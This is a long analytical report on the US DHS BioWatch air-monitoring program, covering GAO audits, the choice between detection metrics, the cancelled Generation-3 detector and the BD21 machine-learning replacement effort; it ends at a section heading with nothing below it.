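Neither group of studies gave a full account of the uncertainties. One of these, the number of organisms it takes to infect a person, affects the objective itself, because DHS defines a catastrophic attack by its casualties. For anthrax, the best estimates come from experiments on nonhuman primates and are very uncertain. If anthrax is less infectious than the modelers assumed, an attack needs a larger cloud to cause 10,000 casualties, and BioWatch is more likely to detect it than the models predict. If anthrax is more infectious,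 the reverse is true. The Sandia researchers used ranges for many of their other assumptions, but they used single estimates from DHS for infectious doses.

Modeling could not have removed this uncertainty, but DHS could have reported it. A mayor told that BioWatch "can detect" a catastrophic attack will plan differently from one told that the chance of detection is between 40% and 90% (these figures are also invented).

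The modeling work on sampler locations was scattered across unpublished reports and spreadsheets, so GAO examined examples that DHS provided and relied on officials to describe the rest. GAO could have missed a better study, though that seems unlikely because DHS was disputing the finding and had every reason to provide one.

### Two ways to score a network

The siting studies had a further problem, which was how they kept score. The obvious measure is the array's probability of detection (Pd), the share of simulated attacks that it catches. Modelers can restrict this to attacks above a certain size, and Brown calls the version for 10,000 infections Pd10k. BioWatch preferred another measure, the fraction of population protected (Fp), which DHS also calls the fraction of population covered. GAO describes Fp as roughly a probability of detection that gives more weight to attacks that infect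 more people. The simplest formula that fits this description is:

Fp = people infected in the attacks the network detects ÷ people infected in all the simulated attacks

The two measures can differ widely. Suppose one attack infects 1,000,000 people and nine others infect 10,500 each. If the network detects only the largest, its Pd is 10%, and its Pd10k is also 10% because every attack exceeds the 10,000 threshold. But the detected attack accounts for 1,000,000 of the 1,094,500 infections, so the network's Fp is about 91%. An official who saw only the Fp score could believe that the network meets DHS's objective, even though it missed nine of the ten catastrophic attacks.

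DHS told GAO that it used Fp because BioWatch has a public health mission and should be scored on its ability to detect the attacks that infect the most people. This argument has considerable merit. Pd gives every attack equal weight, so a network can score poorly for missing attacks that harm almost no one. Brown gives the example of two releases of the same size, one of which drifts over a city and infects about 10,000 people while the other blows out over water and infects about ten.

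Pd10k avoids that fault but has others. It counts detecting an attack on a million people the same as detecting one on 10,001, and it excludes an attack that infects 9,999. Brown adds that in models of subways and buildings, Pd10k often reaches 100% after the first few collectors and then can't help a planner decide whether another is worth buying, whereas Fp can. But a few enormous and perhaps very unlikely attacks can dominate an Fp score, as the invented case shows, and Brown concedes that Fp is harder to explain.

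DHS was probably right to use Fp to decide where to put samplers, but it was wrong to use it to support a claim about attacks with 10,000 casualties, because Pd10k measures detection of those attacks directly. When GAO asked how a particular Fp value would show which attacks the system could detect, officials declined to explain. DHS could have used both measures, since Brown calculates Fp, Pd and Pd10k for the same illustrative network from a single library of attacks.

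DomPrep reported that two DHS offices had separately hired Sandia to assess Generation-3 technology and had asked for different measures. The Office of Health Affairs, which ran BioWatch, wanted the fraction of the population covered, while the Science and Technology Directorate preferred the probability of detection.

The word "protected" is also too strong. The formula above counts everyone infected in a detected attack as protected, although they have already breathed in the agent and will benefit only if they get treatment in time.

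DHS's 2026 grant notice says that BioWatch protects about a third of the US population, which may be a similarly loose claim. Program data in GAO's 2012 audit put Gen-2's coverage at 65% of the people in BioWatch jurisdictions and 21% of the country, which implies that those jurisdictions contained about 32% of the population (21 / 0.65). The network has grown little since then, so the 2026 figure probably counts everyone who lives in a BioWatch jurisdiction, including people the program's own data once counted as not covered.

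### From detection to treatment

In their 2011 evaluation, the National Academies listed conditions that must all hold for BioWatch to help in an attack. The weather has to carry a living agent to people, and enough of it to the samplers. The samplers and laboratories have to work as intended and report in time. Even after a detection, health officials and other authorities have to judge together whether the result means an attack. If five such conditions were independent and each had a 90% chance of holding, all five would hold only 59% of the time.

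The later steps are no more certain. Officials must decide to hand out medicine, an effective medicine must exist, and it must reach the right people in time. The National Academies noted that the evidence on some of these steps came from modeling exercises or health officials' testimony.

The 2011 evaluation also found considerable uncertainty about the likelihood and size of a biological attack. DHS used its Bioterrorism Risk Assessment to guide BioWatch, but the National Academies had criticized the assessment's methods in 2008, especially how it estimated the probability of an attack. In 2010, DHS issued the last full version before GAO's audit without adopting all the recommended changes. Uncertainty about attacks affects how DHS sets requirements, because to detect what GAO calls "attacks of defined types and sizes," the department has to decide which types and sizes to prepare for.

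In 2018, Dunbar and colleagues went further than either body. They wrote that outdoor monitoring, as currently practiced, seemed unlikely to achieve its goal, and recommended replacing it with monitoring indoors and at special events. They cited GAO's audit for the first point, which stretches the audit's findings, but their own argument is stronger. They argued that a city would need a much denser network to be confident that a cloud would reach a detector, and that the cost would probably be prohibitive. Indoor spaces are smaller and have no wind or rain. If Dunbar and colleagues are right, the most useful question for DHS was whether to sample outdoor air at all, and DHS could hardly answer that without knowing what the existing samplers could do.

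### DHS's reply and the fate of the recommendations

GAO recommended that DHS not upgrade Gen-2 until it had set performance requirements, assessed the system against them, and produced a full account of the uncertainties. It also recommended that DHS follow best practices when testing any future changes. DHS agreed to both recommendations but disputed much of the reasoning behind them.

On requirements, DHS replied that its tests had already established what the current equipment could do, and that these results provided "baseline performance requirements" for future improvements. It said it would consider adding measures such as the probability of detection "at a time yet to be determined." GAO answered that a baseline does not show whether the system meets its objective. DHS's reply is circular, because any system meets requirements copied from its own test results. A baseline can show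 that a new detector is better than the old one, but both could still be too weak to detect the attacks DHS cares about.

On assessing the system, DHS said the modeling studies already included its test results. This conflicted with BioWatch officials' earlier statement to GAO that nobody had combined the best available results with the models to reach specific conclusions. DHS also objected that it did use real data in its models. GAO had not denied this, and the siting studies did use the 2004 measurement.

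On uncertainty, DHS said it already understood the limitations well enough but would gather them into a single document by April 30, 2016. Two weeks before that date, *Biodefense* (Currie, 2016), GAO's testimony to a Senate committee, reported that the department was working on the recommendation. DHS had also requested a workshop with outside scientists in response to GAO. According to the National Academies' *Enhancing BioWatch capabilities through technology and collaboration*, the program's manager, Mike Walter, said DHS did not agree with all of GAO's characterizations.

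GAO eventually closed the first recommendation as not implemented. In its status entry, which covers events up to January 2022, GAO credits DHS with sponsoring workshops and having several national laboratories assess the system, but judges that none of this fully met the recommendation's intent. By then, DHS planned to address the matter through its BioWatch replacement program, which was itself falling behind schedule. That plan would set requirements for a future system but would not establish the existing system's capabilities.

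GAO closed the second recommendation as implemented after DHS changed its guidance so that programs test technology earlier and applied the change in a project to enhance BioWatch. In that project, a demonstration with simulants covered the whole process from collecting the aerosol to identifying the agent. DHS canceled the project in 2018 after concluding, partly from the demonstration, that the enhancements were neither technically feasible nor affordable.

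## The cancelled Generation-3 detector

DHS deployed Gen-2 before establishing what it could do. For Gen-3, the intended automated replacement, the department first wrote requirements, then paid independent laboratories to run tests, and cancelled the purchase in April 2014. Gen-3 is the clearest example in BioWatch's history of DHS testing a technology before deciding whether to buy it.

### A laboratory in a box

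Gen-3 was meant to collect an air sample every 4 to 6 hours, prepare it, run PCR, read the result and send it to health officials over a network, without anyone having to take a filter to a laboratory. According to GAO's 2012 audit, DHS expected to cut the time to detection from as much as 36 hours to 6 hours or less. That would matter most in places like subway stations, where new people keep walking into contaminated air while a filter waits for collection. DHS also hoped to save the cost of collecting filters daily.

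Much of the technology already existed, but nobody had combined an air collector and a PCR reader for this purpose outside a laboratory. A technician can prepare fresh reagents (the chemicals that PCR needs) and notice when a sample looks wrong, while an automated machine has to carry its own reagents and keep working in dust and exhaust fumes. Running several PCR tests in one tube saves reagents, but the chemicals may interfere with one another, and the National Academies noted that combining tests makes them less sensitive. DHS officials also told GAO that if the networked system was insecure, hackers could plant false results or shut it down.

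False positives become a bigger problem when detectors run so many tests. DHS planned to deploy 2,322 detectors, each running eight cycles a day, for a total of about 6.8 million cycles a year. At the false-alarm rate BioWatch's laboratories once had, roughly one for every 9,400 filters, the network would have produced about 720 false alarms a year. DHS set a limit of 1 in 10 million. If that means one per 10 million cycles, it allows about two false alarms every three years. However, a National Academies committee pointed out that DHS had not specified whether the limit applied to each cycle or to a period of time.

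The limit had to be strict because BioWatch officials hoped that local officials would trust a Gen-3 result enough to act on it without waiting for a laboratory to confirm it. With Gen-2, cities had learned to wait for confirmation before acting.

### From research to approval

DHS's Science and Technology Directorate requested proposals for a Bioagent Autonomous Network Detector (BAND) in September 2003 and made its first awards the following April. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, working with industry, developed a separate machine, the Autonomous Pathogen Detection System. In December 2007 the Office of Health Affairs fielded prototypes of the Livermore machine as a stopgap. An automated system that the BioWatch office tested in New York in 2008 crashed repeatedly.

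In February 2008 DHS was already asking Congress for money to buy 150 automated sensors, among other things. A month later its leaders issued planning guidance that called for automated detectors in all major cities, warnings in under 6 hours, and a cut of more than half in each site's operating cost. Congress provided $34.5 million for Gen-3 and called for competitive bidding on the first phase of testing. In October 2008 DHS concluded that the stopgap would need almost as much testing as the BAND machine, and decided to test the two together. Five companies bid, and DHS gave contracts to two. One offered M-BAND, which came out of the BAND research, and the other offered the Next Generation Automated Detection System (NG-ADS), which used the Livermore technology.

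The deputy secretary of DHS approved the acquisition in October 2009, which allowed testing to begin but did not authorize production. DHS had moved the decision up by 14 months, leaving BioWatch staff about six weeks to write documents that they said would normally take at least eight months. The approval memorandum noted that significant data were missing. There was no full cost estimate, no satisfactory plan for maintaining the machines, and no "concept of operations," in which an agency works out with the eventual users how they will use a system. The deputy secretary asked for quarterly progress reports.

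### What the tests found

The first round of testing, Phase I, ran from May 2010 to June 2011. Officials had planned to run all the tests at once, but contract delays led them to run one at a time, which let them decide after each whether to continue.

DHS dropped M-BAND early. The detector went through the test of air collection at the Army's Edgewood center, then an evaluation of the PCR tests at Los Alamos National Laboratory, where it produced both false positives and false negatives. DHS concluded that M-BAND's problems could not be overcome and continued with NG-ADS alone.

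At Los Alamos, NG-ADS did about as well as the PCR tests BioWatch was already using, with one exception in sensitivity. But the Los Alamos tests took place in clean conditions and covered only part of the machine. At Edgewood, its collector had captured less of the sample than expected. At Dugway Proving Ground, testers put live agents directly into the machine's analyzer, which needed more organisms to produce a positive result than the manufacturer had predicted. When they tested the complete machine in a chamber, it was less sensitive than expected to every agent they tried.

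In the last test, 12 machines ran for about 14 weeks in Chicago, indoors and outdoors. The independent group that ran the test judged NG-ADS suitable for BioWatch, with two caveats: nobody had fully tested its information network, and the detector broke down too often, on average once every 4.5 days. Repairs were fairly easy, so the machine still exceeded its availability requirement, but they would have been expensive over time. If the 4.5 days applies to each machine, a network of 2,322 would have needed about 500 repairs a day.

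GAO compared the results with the five requirements that DHS had called non-negotiable:

| Requirement | Standard set in 2009 | Result for NG-ADS |
|---|---|---|
| Agents detected | All five | Detected four; legal restrictions prevented a test of the fifth |
| Sensitivity | 60 particles per cubic meter of air | Missed by orders of magnitude |
| Time to result | 6 hours | Met |
| Availability | 95% | Met, at 98% |
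| False positives | No more than 1 in 10 million | None seen, but too few cycles to judge |

The false-positive result is much weaker than it sounds. If all 12 machines in Chicago had completed eight cycles a day without interruption, they would have run about 9,400 cycles. Seeing no false positives in that many cycles rules out, with 95% confidence, only rates higher than about 1 in 3,100. At that rate, the full network would have produced six false alarms a day. DHS could not check its requirement of 1 in 10 million, because demonstrating that rate takes about 30 million cycles without an error, and BioWatch's own documents estimated that the necessary testing would last 33.5 years.

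The failure on sensitivity is also hard to interpret. BioWatch officials told GAO that they had based the target of 60 particles on what they thought the technology could achieve, and the target did not come from any analysis of what the public needed. The detector missed it by orders of magnitude, so the officials had badly misjudged the technology, but the machine may still have been sensitive enough to be useful.

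DHS tried to work this out afterward through a modeling study that its BioWatch office commissioned from Sandia National Laboratories in June 2011. BioWatch officials said the results, delivered in January 2012, confirmed that they could relax the requirement without much effect on public health, because a machine that reports sooner can miss somewhat more and still save as many people. In March 2012 the office asked DHS to approve a looser standard.

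DHS lowered the standard after the only remaining candidate had failed it. This invites suspicion, and DHS later acknowledged that it needed to explain such changes better. The change would be reasonable if the new standard reflected the detector's purpose, but GAO found in 2015 that it did not, because DHS had derived the new figure from Gen-2's performance and nobody had established which attacks Gen-2 could detect. DHS disagreed and said that it had linked the standard to reducing casualties.

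### The 2012 audit

GAO began its audit of the acquisition in January 2012 at the request of Senator Susan Collins and the chairmen of two House subcommittees. DomPrep attributes the House request partly to the rising cost estimate. GAO published its findings on September 10.

DHS's rules called for an office to describe the capability it lacked without naming a solution, and then to compare at least three ways of providing it. The BioWatch office's statement of need named automated detectors as the only viable solution. The office finished the statement in October 2009, more than a year and a half after DHS's leaders had called for automated detectors in every major city. Officials told GAO that they knew the statement was not a systematic justification, but that DHS had directed them to go ahead because the department already agreed on the solution. None of the officials GAO interviewed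 in several DHS offices could describe a process by which the department had decided it needed Gen-3.

The analysis of alternatives considered two ways to expand BioWatch. DHS could install automated detectors, or it could add more of the existing samplers and collect their filters every 8 hours. The second option could not meet DHS's goal of a warning in under 6 hours, which left automated detectors as the only possible choice. The office did not consider keeping manual samplers in most places and installing automated ones where speed mattered most, although officials acknowledged to GAO that a mix might be more cost-effective.

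It also did not examine how much faster detection would help. GAO's 2015 audit cited a model of an anthrax attack in which detecting the attack after 2 days and distributing medicine over the next 10 led to more deaths than detecting it after 5 days and distributing medicine over the next 2. A city that funded faster detection by cutting back on medicine distribution could therefore have more deaths. For diseases that take more than a week to cause symptoms, Sandia's models gave similar outcomes whether detection took 4 hours or 36. When GAO asked for evidence for the expected benefits of automation, DHS officials referred to Sandia's models and said that it was "common sense."

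GAO recommended that DHS reconsider the need for Generation-3 and the alternatives to it before continuing. In a letter of August 31, 2012, which GAO printed with its findings, DHS agreed to do so but not to pause the program. It intended to invite bids for the next round of testing in the meantime, to avoid "a substantial delay in obtaining this important bio-defense capability." BioWatch officials also told GAO that they had resubmitted the original statement of need for review. GAO objected that this would defeat the purpose of the recommendation.

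In July 2012 the Los Angeles Times reported that the prototypes were neither durable nor sensitive enough to detect an attack reliably, and two House subcommittees scheduled a hearing for the week GAO's audit came out. The newspaper compared the findings with officials' public statements. On March 29, 2012, Alexander Garza, who led the Office of Health Affairs, had told a House panel that Gen-3's development was "right where it needs to be." According to GAO, he also told the panel that the technology had been challenging to develop. Even with that qualification, his assurance was misleading, because DHS had by then postponed its next major decision on Gen-3 twice and the machine had failed a requirement that the department called non-negotiable.

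### What Gen-3 would have cost, and what DHS spent

Published estimates of Gen-3's cost range from $2.1 billion to $5.8 billion, mostly because they cover different periods and allow for different amounts of risk.

| Estimate | What it represents |
|---|---|
| $2.1 billion | DHS's 2009 figure, through fiscal 2020, with no allowance for risk |
| $3.8 billion | June 2011 figure, through fiscal 2028, with a 28% chance that the cost would be this or less |
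| $4.5 billion | The same estimate at a 50% chance |
| $5.8 billion | The same estimate at an 80% chance, which DHS used for planning |

BioWatch officials told GAO that most of the increase from $2.1 billion to $5.8 billion came from including risk. Their own figures only partly support this. The allowance for risk accounts for about $2 billion, the difference between the $3.8 billion and $5.8 billion estimates. The other $1.7 billion comes from things like the eight additional years and the more thorough accounting.

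The Los Angeles Times put the cost of the first five years of operation at $3.1 billion, which is hard to reconcile with GAO's breakdown. Five years of full operation at $364 million a year would cost $1.8 billion. Adding $89 million for more testing, $300 million for production and $223 million for deployment brings the total to about $2.4 billion. The newspaper's figure may come from a different DHS estimate or count the deployment years differently. It should not be read as part of the $5.8 billion.

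In 2007, Jay Cohen, a DHS undersecretary, told Congress that Gen-3 would probably be "four times cheaper to operate." GAO later found that the planned network would cost about four times as much each year as Gen-2, $364 million compared with $87 million. Each test would cost $54 instead of $400, but DHS planned to buy four times as many machines and run each one eight times as often. The larger network would have covered 33% of the US population, up from 21%. Each extra percentage point would have cost about $23 million a year, compared with about $4 million for each point Gen-2 covered, though the extra money would also have paid for faster results.

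Much of that extra cost came from the plan to expand BioWatch. In 2015 DHS estimated that an automated network with roughly Gen-2's coverage would cost $96 million a year to run, compared with $85 million for Gen-2. The estimate excludes the cost of the machines and of the local staff needed to interpret their results, but it suggests that DHS could have proposed a much more modest project.

DHS spent very little of the projected $5.8 billion. GAO put spending at $104 million through fiscal 2011, excluding the Science and Technology Directorate's earlier BAND research. The Los Angeles Times reported in September 2012 that DHS had spent more than $150 million developing the new sensors, a total that may include the BAND research, spending in 2012, or both. Neither figure covers the last 19 months before the cancellation, so the final cost was probably somewhat above $150 million, or about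 3% of the projection.

### The cancellation

The Institute for Defense Analyses, a nonprofit research organization, completed a new analysis of alternatives for DHS in 2013. GAO reported that DHS interpreted the analysis as showing that an automated system's advantages over the manual one did not justify the cost of switching completely.

In a decision memorandum of April 24, 2014, DHS canceled the acquisition and made Gen-2 the official system for detecting biological threats in the air. But it also directed its Science and Technology Directorate to explore an effective and affordable automated detector, or other improvements.

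DHS publicly attributed the decision to cost. Magnuson, in *Homeland Security news*, quotes a department spokesman on the need for "cost-effective acquisition" and an unnamed official who said the follow-on work was moving to other parts of DHS "for fiscal reasons." GAO gave more weight to the poor test results, which had raised too much uncertainty about both cost and performance. The two explanations are compatible, since a machine that needs constant repairs costs more to run.

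### How the tests compared with best practices

In 2015 GAO compared Phase I with GAO's own eight best practices for testing devices that detect threats. It judged that DHS had followed one fully, six partly and one not at all. GAO counted the weak testing of contaminants and the missing link between requirements and BioWatch's purpose under three practices each, so the partial scores overstate the number of separate faults.

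DHS did best at designing individual experiments. At Dugway, testers varied the amount of agent systematically, estimated the chance of detection at each level and calculated the uncertainty. They used both live and killed agents to estimate how the complete machine would respond to live ones. DHS had also surveyed the market and made companies demonstrate their machines before it awarded contracts. But it did not formally assess the project's risks until Phase I was over, by which time it had committed to a schedule and a budget.

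DHS did worse at reproducing the machine's operating conditions. To check whether urban dirt interfered with PCR, Dugway used material washed from real BioWatch filters. DHS had mixed the washings together, which probably diluted any subway dust, and had not told the researchers where the filters came from. The researchers found no interference. Later, in Chicago, machines on underground platforms malfunctioned more often than the others, possibly because of metallic dust from train brakes. DHS could have discovered such a problem earlier and more cheaply by testing brake dust separately at realistic concentrations.

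BioWatch officials replied that Phase I was only meant to find out what the market could offer and that they had planned tougher tests for Phase II. But in their test plan, officials gave the goal of Phase I as evaluating whether the machines could meet the requirements, which included withstanding metallic dust.

GAO gave one outright failing mark, for leaving out the users. The Office of Health Affairs relied on its own experts, some with local public health experience, to write the technical requirements. It kept city officials informed and invited them to watch some tests, but did not ask them to help decide what the detector had to do. This was a serious omission because those officials would have had to decide whether to close a subway based on the detector's results. One official who tested NG-ADS described months of training just to understand the equipment.

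DHS received its only full mark for learning from results, and GAO counted the cancellation in DHS's favor. The department's own review reached several of the same conclusions as GAO, including that state and local officials should help write requirements and that DHS should document its reasons for rushing any future purchase.

### Two readings of the same record

One interpretation is that DHS nearly bought an unproven system and outsiders stopped it. The strongest evidence for this is from 2008 and 2009, when DHS asked for money for 150 sensors before it had tested them properly, set its goals before it had justified them, and approved the acquisition while acknowledging that important data were missing. DHS remained optimistic after Phase I. Defense Daily's *As Phase I of Bio Watch Winds Down, DHS Looks to Begin* reported that Bob Hooks, a senior official in the Office of Health Affairs,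 saw every indication that the field test had "worked well," though he would not call it an unequivocal success before the analysis was finished. In August 2012 DHS was still refusing to pause. Federal News Network reported GAO's view that the cancellation was inevitable once DHS finally followed its own acquisition policies, and that things would probably have gone very differently had it done so from 2008.

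The more favorable interpretation is that DHS tested the machine before buying it and stopped because of the results. The 2009 approval allowed only testing. DHS dropped M-BAND after it failed, and commissioned the Sandia study seven months before GAO began its audit. On August 16, 2012, DHS's acquisition board declined to approve the next phase and ordered a new analysis of alternatives. The board let the BioWatch office invite bids for more testing, but the office needed the board's permission before signing a contract. Under the schedule at the time, DHS would not have decided on full production until 2016, so it cancelled Gen-3 about two years before it could have made the main purchase.

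"Nearly bought" is therefore too strong for 2012, but it fairly describes 2008, when DHS wanted to deploy a stopgap that it soon decided needed much more testing. The tests had gaps but were good enough to expose the machine's main weaknesses. DHS was much worse at deciding what it needed and why, which made the results harder to use. The cancellation came 34 months after the end of Phase I, partly because DHS could conclude little from a failed sensitivity test without a justified standard.

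Outside pressure probably made a real difference to the board's decision to order a new analysis, though how much is hard to say. GAO attributes the order to both the Phase I results and outside reviews. Those results alone had not led DHS to reconsider the alternatives in the 14 months before the board met. The board ordered the analysis 25 days before GAO published its audit, but GAO had been questioning officials since January and the Los Angeles Times had published its investigation in July.

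## The later replacement effort and BioWatch in 2026

After cancelling Gen-3, DHS tried to speed up BioWatch by adding triggers, devices that monitor the air continuously and react when they detect biological material. It cancelled this enhancement project in September 2018, partly because the triggers raised too many false alarms. In October, DHS began a demonstration of the same kind of device for a new program, Biological Detection for the 21st Century (BD21), which it intended to replace BioWatch completely.

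BD21 is a good test of whether DHS had learned from Gen-3. It also relied on machine learning, in which software learns a task from data, so it is the part of the BioWatch record closest to assessing AI.

### How BD21 would have worked

A trigger shines ultraviolet light on airborne particles. If a particle gives off light in a certain band of wavelengths, the device treats it as biological, but it cannot identify the organism. GAO reported in its May 2021 audit that pollen, soil and diesel exhaust can give off light in the same range as a threat agent.

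DHS planned to stop using the triggers' built-in software and use the devices only as sensors. They would send their readings over a network to an anomaly detection algorithm, which would also use weather data. The algorithm would learn what is normal for the air at each site and flag departures from it. An alert would switch on a collector to draw air through a filter. First responders would test the filter on the spot with portable equipment, and a laboratory would then check the result with PCR, as BioWatch does.

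DHS expected this to cut the time to detection to between 4 and 9 hours, mostly because officials would no longer have to wait for a daily sampling period to end. They could also take simple precautions after the portable test, such as redirecting a building's ventilation or keeping people out, and save more disruptive measures for after the laboratory result. This was sensible given BioWatch's history, since cities had received alarms without an agreed way to respond in stages.

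DHS wanted BD21 to detect new and altered organisms as well as familiar ones, but the PCR test in the last step finds only DNA that its designers already know about. An unfamiliar pathogen could set off the algorithm and then test negative in the laboratory. So could a cloud of pollen, and the city would need another laboratory method to tell the two apart.

### Sensors before requirements

DHS installed the first BD21 device on December 22, 2018, without announcing it, and planned to add devices at 11 more sites. The Los Angeles Times (2019) revealed this the following February, along with the contents of a report that DHS's scientific staff had commissioned from the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory.

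The Johns Hopkins report described tests of four triggers at the Army's Edgewood center in May and June 2018. All four failed to detect fine, unclumped anthrax spores, the kind experts would expect a skilled attacker to use. The triggers detected small particles of a stand-in for smallpox and other viruses in 8 of 168 attempts, or just under 5%. Outside experts told the newspaper that triggers would also miss low concentrations of tularemia bacteria, which can still be dangerous because very few bacteria can infect someone.

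James McDonnell, who then ran the CWMD Office, said that the results "raise concerns" but that DHS would solve the problems as it rolled the system out. He said he was reining in the scientists a little: "Don't let perfection be the enemy of good enough." That principle is reasonable if an agency has defined "good enough," but DHS had not yet done so for BD21, and a detector that misses 95% of simulated viruses would fall short of most definitions.

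McDonnell hoped to deploy as many as 9,000 devices by 2025. If each gave one false alarm a year (a hypothetical rate), the network would produce about 25 a day. He said he would "probably" try to close a place like New York's Pennsylvania Station if a trigger and a handheld device both indicated a pathogen. The Johns Hopkins report had recommended against buying the handheld devices, partly because civilian officials would wait for a laboratory result before ordering an evacuation.

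The armed forces have used triggers for years in the Middle East and South Korea, with frequent false alarms. They can tolerate these because soldiers can put on masks and protective suits and take them off afterward, but a railway station has no similarly easy response.

McDonnell also wanted to run BD21 for $80 million a year, the same as BioWatch. That is about $8,900 for each of 9,000 devices, compared with roughly $133,000 for each of BioWatch's 600 or so collectors. The plan could only work if the algorithm made most of the filter collection and laboratory testing unnecessary. By 2021 DHS had decided that workers would keep collecting filters every day, at least until the algorithm was proven. This was prudent, but it removed the expected savings on laboratory work.

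GAO describes the early installations more mildly than the newspaper does, saying that DHS placed sensors in 12 jurisdictions to record ordinary outdoor air and find out whether the idea was feasible. Both accounts are probably accurate, since the devices could collect useful data while the head of the office talked about supplanting BioWatch "within the next couple of years." Even so, the order of events resembled Gen-3's, because DHS did not approve its formal statement of why it needed BD21 until June 2019, six months after the first installation.

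### What GAO found in 2021

GAO concluded it was too early to know whether the algorithm would reduce false alarms, because nobody had developed one for detecting biological agents in a civilian city. Officials from BD21 and the Defense Department said the triggers themselves had not improved. BD21's success therefore depended heavily on the algorithm, its least mature component.

To build the algorithm, developers added simulated attacks to some of the recordings of ordinary air. They trained some versions on data with the attacks labeled and others on unlabeled data, and set part of the data aside for testing. They needed some method like this because nobody can release anthrax in a city to collect training examples. But the resulting score measures how well an algorithm finds simulated attacks. If the simulation made a virus easier for the sensor to detect than a real one would be, the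 algorithm would look better than it was.

An algorithm can learn to ignore pollen, but it can't detect particles that left no trace in the sensor's readings. Some of the 160 misses at Edgewood may have come from the triggers' built-in software, in which case a better algorithm might have caught them. Others may have come from the sensors themselves, and no algorithm could have prevented those.

BD21 officials planned to run the old and new software on the same sensors in the same surroundings and compare their false-alarm rates, a step GAO thought necessary. Software that never raises an alarm would do well on this comparison, so it should be paired with a test of how many attacks each version misses. DHS planned chamber tests of whether the algorithm could distinguish threat agents from the background.

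A separate study by the Institute for Defense Analyses compared ways of arranging BD21. Its November 2020 draft found that every option would be worth its cost. Outdoors, however, a system that collected air only after an alert had a low probability of detection and the highest expected casualties. BD21 would have to collect air continuously, as BioWatch already did, to perform about as well as BioWatch outdoors. The indoor results were more promising, and DHS decided to start indoors. All of the findings assumed that the algorithm, then a limited prototype, would work.

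The study used BioWatch as its baseline, but DHS had never established what BioWatch could detect, so no one could judge from "comparable to BioWatch" whether BD21 would be good enough. GAO repeated its 2015 advice on setting requirements.

GAO also examined how DHS planned to judge whether BD21 was ready. A technology readiness assessment rates a technology on a nine-level scale, from early research to successful use in its final setting. DHS had issued a guide to these assessments in September 2020, and GAO compared the guide with eight GAO best practices. The guide met four and partly met three. It did not meet the remaining one because it did not explain how to ensure that the assessors were independent and objective. It also gave no instructions for handling dissent.

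DHS replied that it had already fixed the guide. GAO read the updated version, found the same gap and kept the recommendation open. *Weapons of Mass Destruction* (Sherman, 2024), GAO's testimony to a House subcommittee, reports that DHS closed the gap in May 2022.

The gap in the guide does not prove that the assessments would have been biased, but rules on independence and dissent matter most when a leader is telling scientists not to insist on perfection. DHS intended the Johns Hopkins laboratory to conduct the first assessment with the Science and Technology Directorate. Johns Hopkins had shown in its report on the triggers that it would deliver bad news. But it had also written the criteria for BD21's technical maturity, and the directorate was part of DHS.

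### Had DHS learned from Gen-3?

In some ways it clearly had. BD21 staff held workshops with first responders and public health officials in 2019 and later surveyed more than 200 likely users. In March 2021, before the decision to start development, they finished the concept of operations, the plan for how people would use the system. Gen-3 had reached that decision without such a plan. DHS also chose to test the riskiest component first, and said that BD21 might not continue if the algorithm showed no realistic path to meeting its requirements.

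DHS had made less progress in deciding what it needed. It planned to base BD21's requirements partly on what existing sensors could do. This would avoid repeating Gen-3's impossible sensitivity target, but it could lead DHS to set a target just because the equipment could meet it. DHS also relied on the 2013 analysis that had helped end Gen-3, rather than comparing a broad range of solutions for BD21. Officials considered that analysis still relevant because trigger technology had not advanced significantly since, but that was also a reason to doubt a new system built around triggers.

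The schedule was also hard to reconcile with the view, shared by DHS and Defense Department officials, that the algorithm could take years. In March 2021, DHS hoped to invite bids in fiscal 2022 and field the system as early as fiscal 2025, according to Defense Daily's *DHS Hopes To Issue RFP For Next-Generation Biodetection System In FY '22* (2021).

Critics expected problems with BD21. *Saving Sisyphus*, a 2021 report by the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense, a group of former officials and other experts, includes a fictional anthrax attack on World Cup crowds. In the story, Philadelphia has had BD21 for a year, and its responders are so used to daily nuisance alarms that they are not surprised when the equipment fails. Real health officials had already come to treat BioWatch's alarms in much the same way.

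### How BD21 ended

In June 2022, the under secretary for management, who oversees DHS's largest purchases, postponed all of BD21's acquisition milestones until DHS had assessed its current and planned capabilities. He also told the program to work only on maturing "agent-agnostic" detectors, which do not look for particular organisms. Gary Rasicot, then acting head of the CWMD Office, had begun a review of all the office's biosurveillance programs in January and had told the under secretary about it. Rasicot described these events at a July hearing, published as the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs' *Addressing Weapons of Mass Destruction and Health Security Threats to the Homeland* (2023). "We are on hold there," he said, until the office understood what the technology could provide.

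Senator Rob Portman was not satisfied and wanted a deadline, arguing that without one the technology and the threats would keep evolving. His worry was fair, because the program had been trying to replace its equipment since 2003. But a deadline would not have made the algorithm work, and the pause is good evidence that DHS had improved. The department had approved the Gen-3 acquisition while acknowledging that important data were missing, but it withheld approval of BD21 because such data were missing.

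DHS does not seem to have announced a formal cancellation of BD21. On March 20, 2024, Sherman told a House subcommittee that BD21 was one of two significant biodefense efforts that the CWMD Office was managing, and that DHS had still not shown that it was assessing the technology's readiness before key decisions. Callahan (2024), who ran the office, did not mention BD21 in *Securing our Nation from WMDs*, her testimony to the same subcommittee that day. She described work on "Environmental Biological Detection," which focused on mature technologies that could enhance BioWatch in the near term.

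If this effort was what remained of BD21, DHS had gone back to improving BioWatch piece by piece, the approach it had given up in 2018. Most likely, BD21 went on hold in 2022, shrank into this smaller effort by early 2024 and never reached a decision to buy anything.

### BioWatch in 2026

BioWatch has therefore outlasted three attempts to replace or upgrade it. In July 2026 DHS invited state and local agencies to apply for $35 million to keep it running, in up to 40 awards of $100,000 to $6 million each. FEMA manages the grants, which can run until July 31, 2031. They pay for the daily work on the network's roughly 600 samplers in more than 30 metropolitan areas, and some also pay for laboratory work, but none may be used for research.

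The notice lists nine performance measures, all percentages. Five cover the collectors and their filters: the percentage of time the collectors are running, and the percentages of collectors properly tracked and maintained, used filters collected, fresh filters installed, and samples that arrive on time. The other four are the percentages of operators with training, advisory committee meetings that a field manager attends, problems that staff correct by the deadline, and samples that reach the laboratory as the procedures specify.

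The list of measures includes attendance at meetings, which is appropriate because the grants mainly pay for field operations and a city can't control whether a cloud of anthrax would reach its samplers. FEMA has the final say over changes to the network's design and the location of collectors, so a measure of detection should apply to FEMA and not to the cities it pays. The notice adds that the program office will communicate other measures and targets, and that BioWatch has a quality assurance program for its laboratory results.

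DHS does not appear to have published such a measure. Officials have instead offered reassurance about the laboratory method. Callahan told Congress that BioWatch's technology is "proven, reliable," and noted that it uses PCR, the national standard. Rasicot had used the same two adjectives in 2022. PCR is proven and reliable, but GAO's doubts were about the network as a whole.

### Why nothing has replaced it

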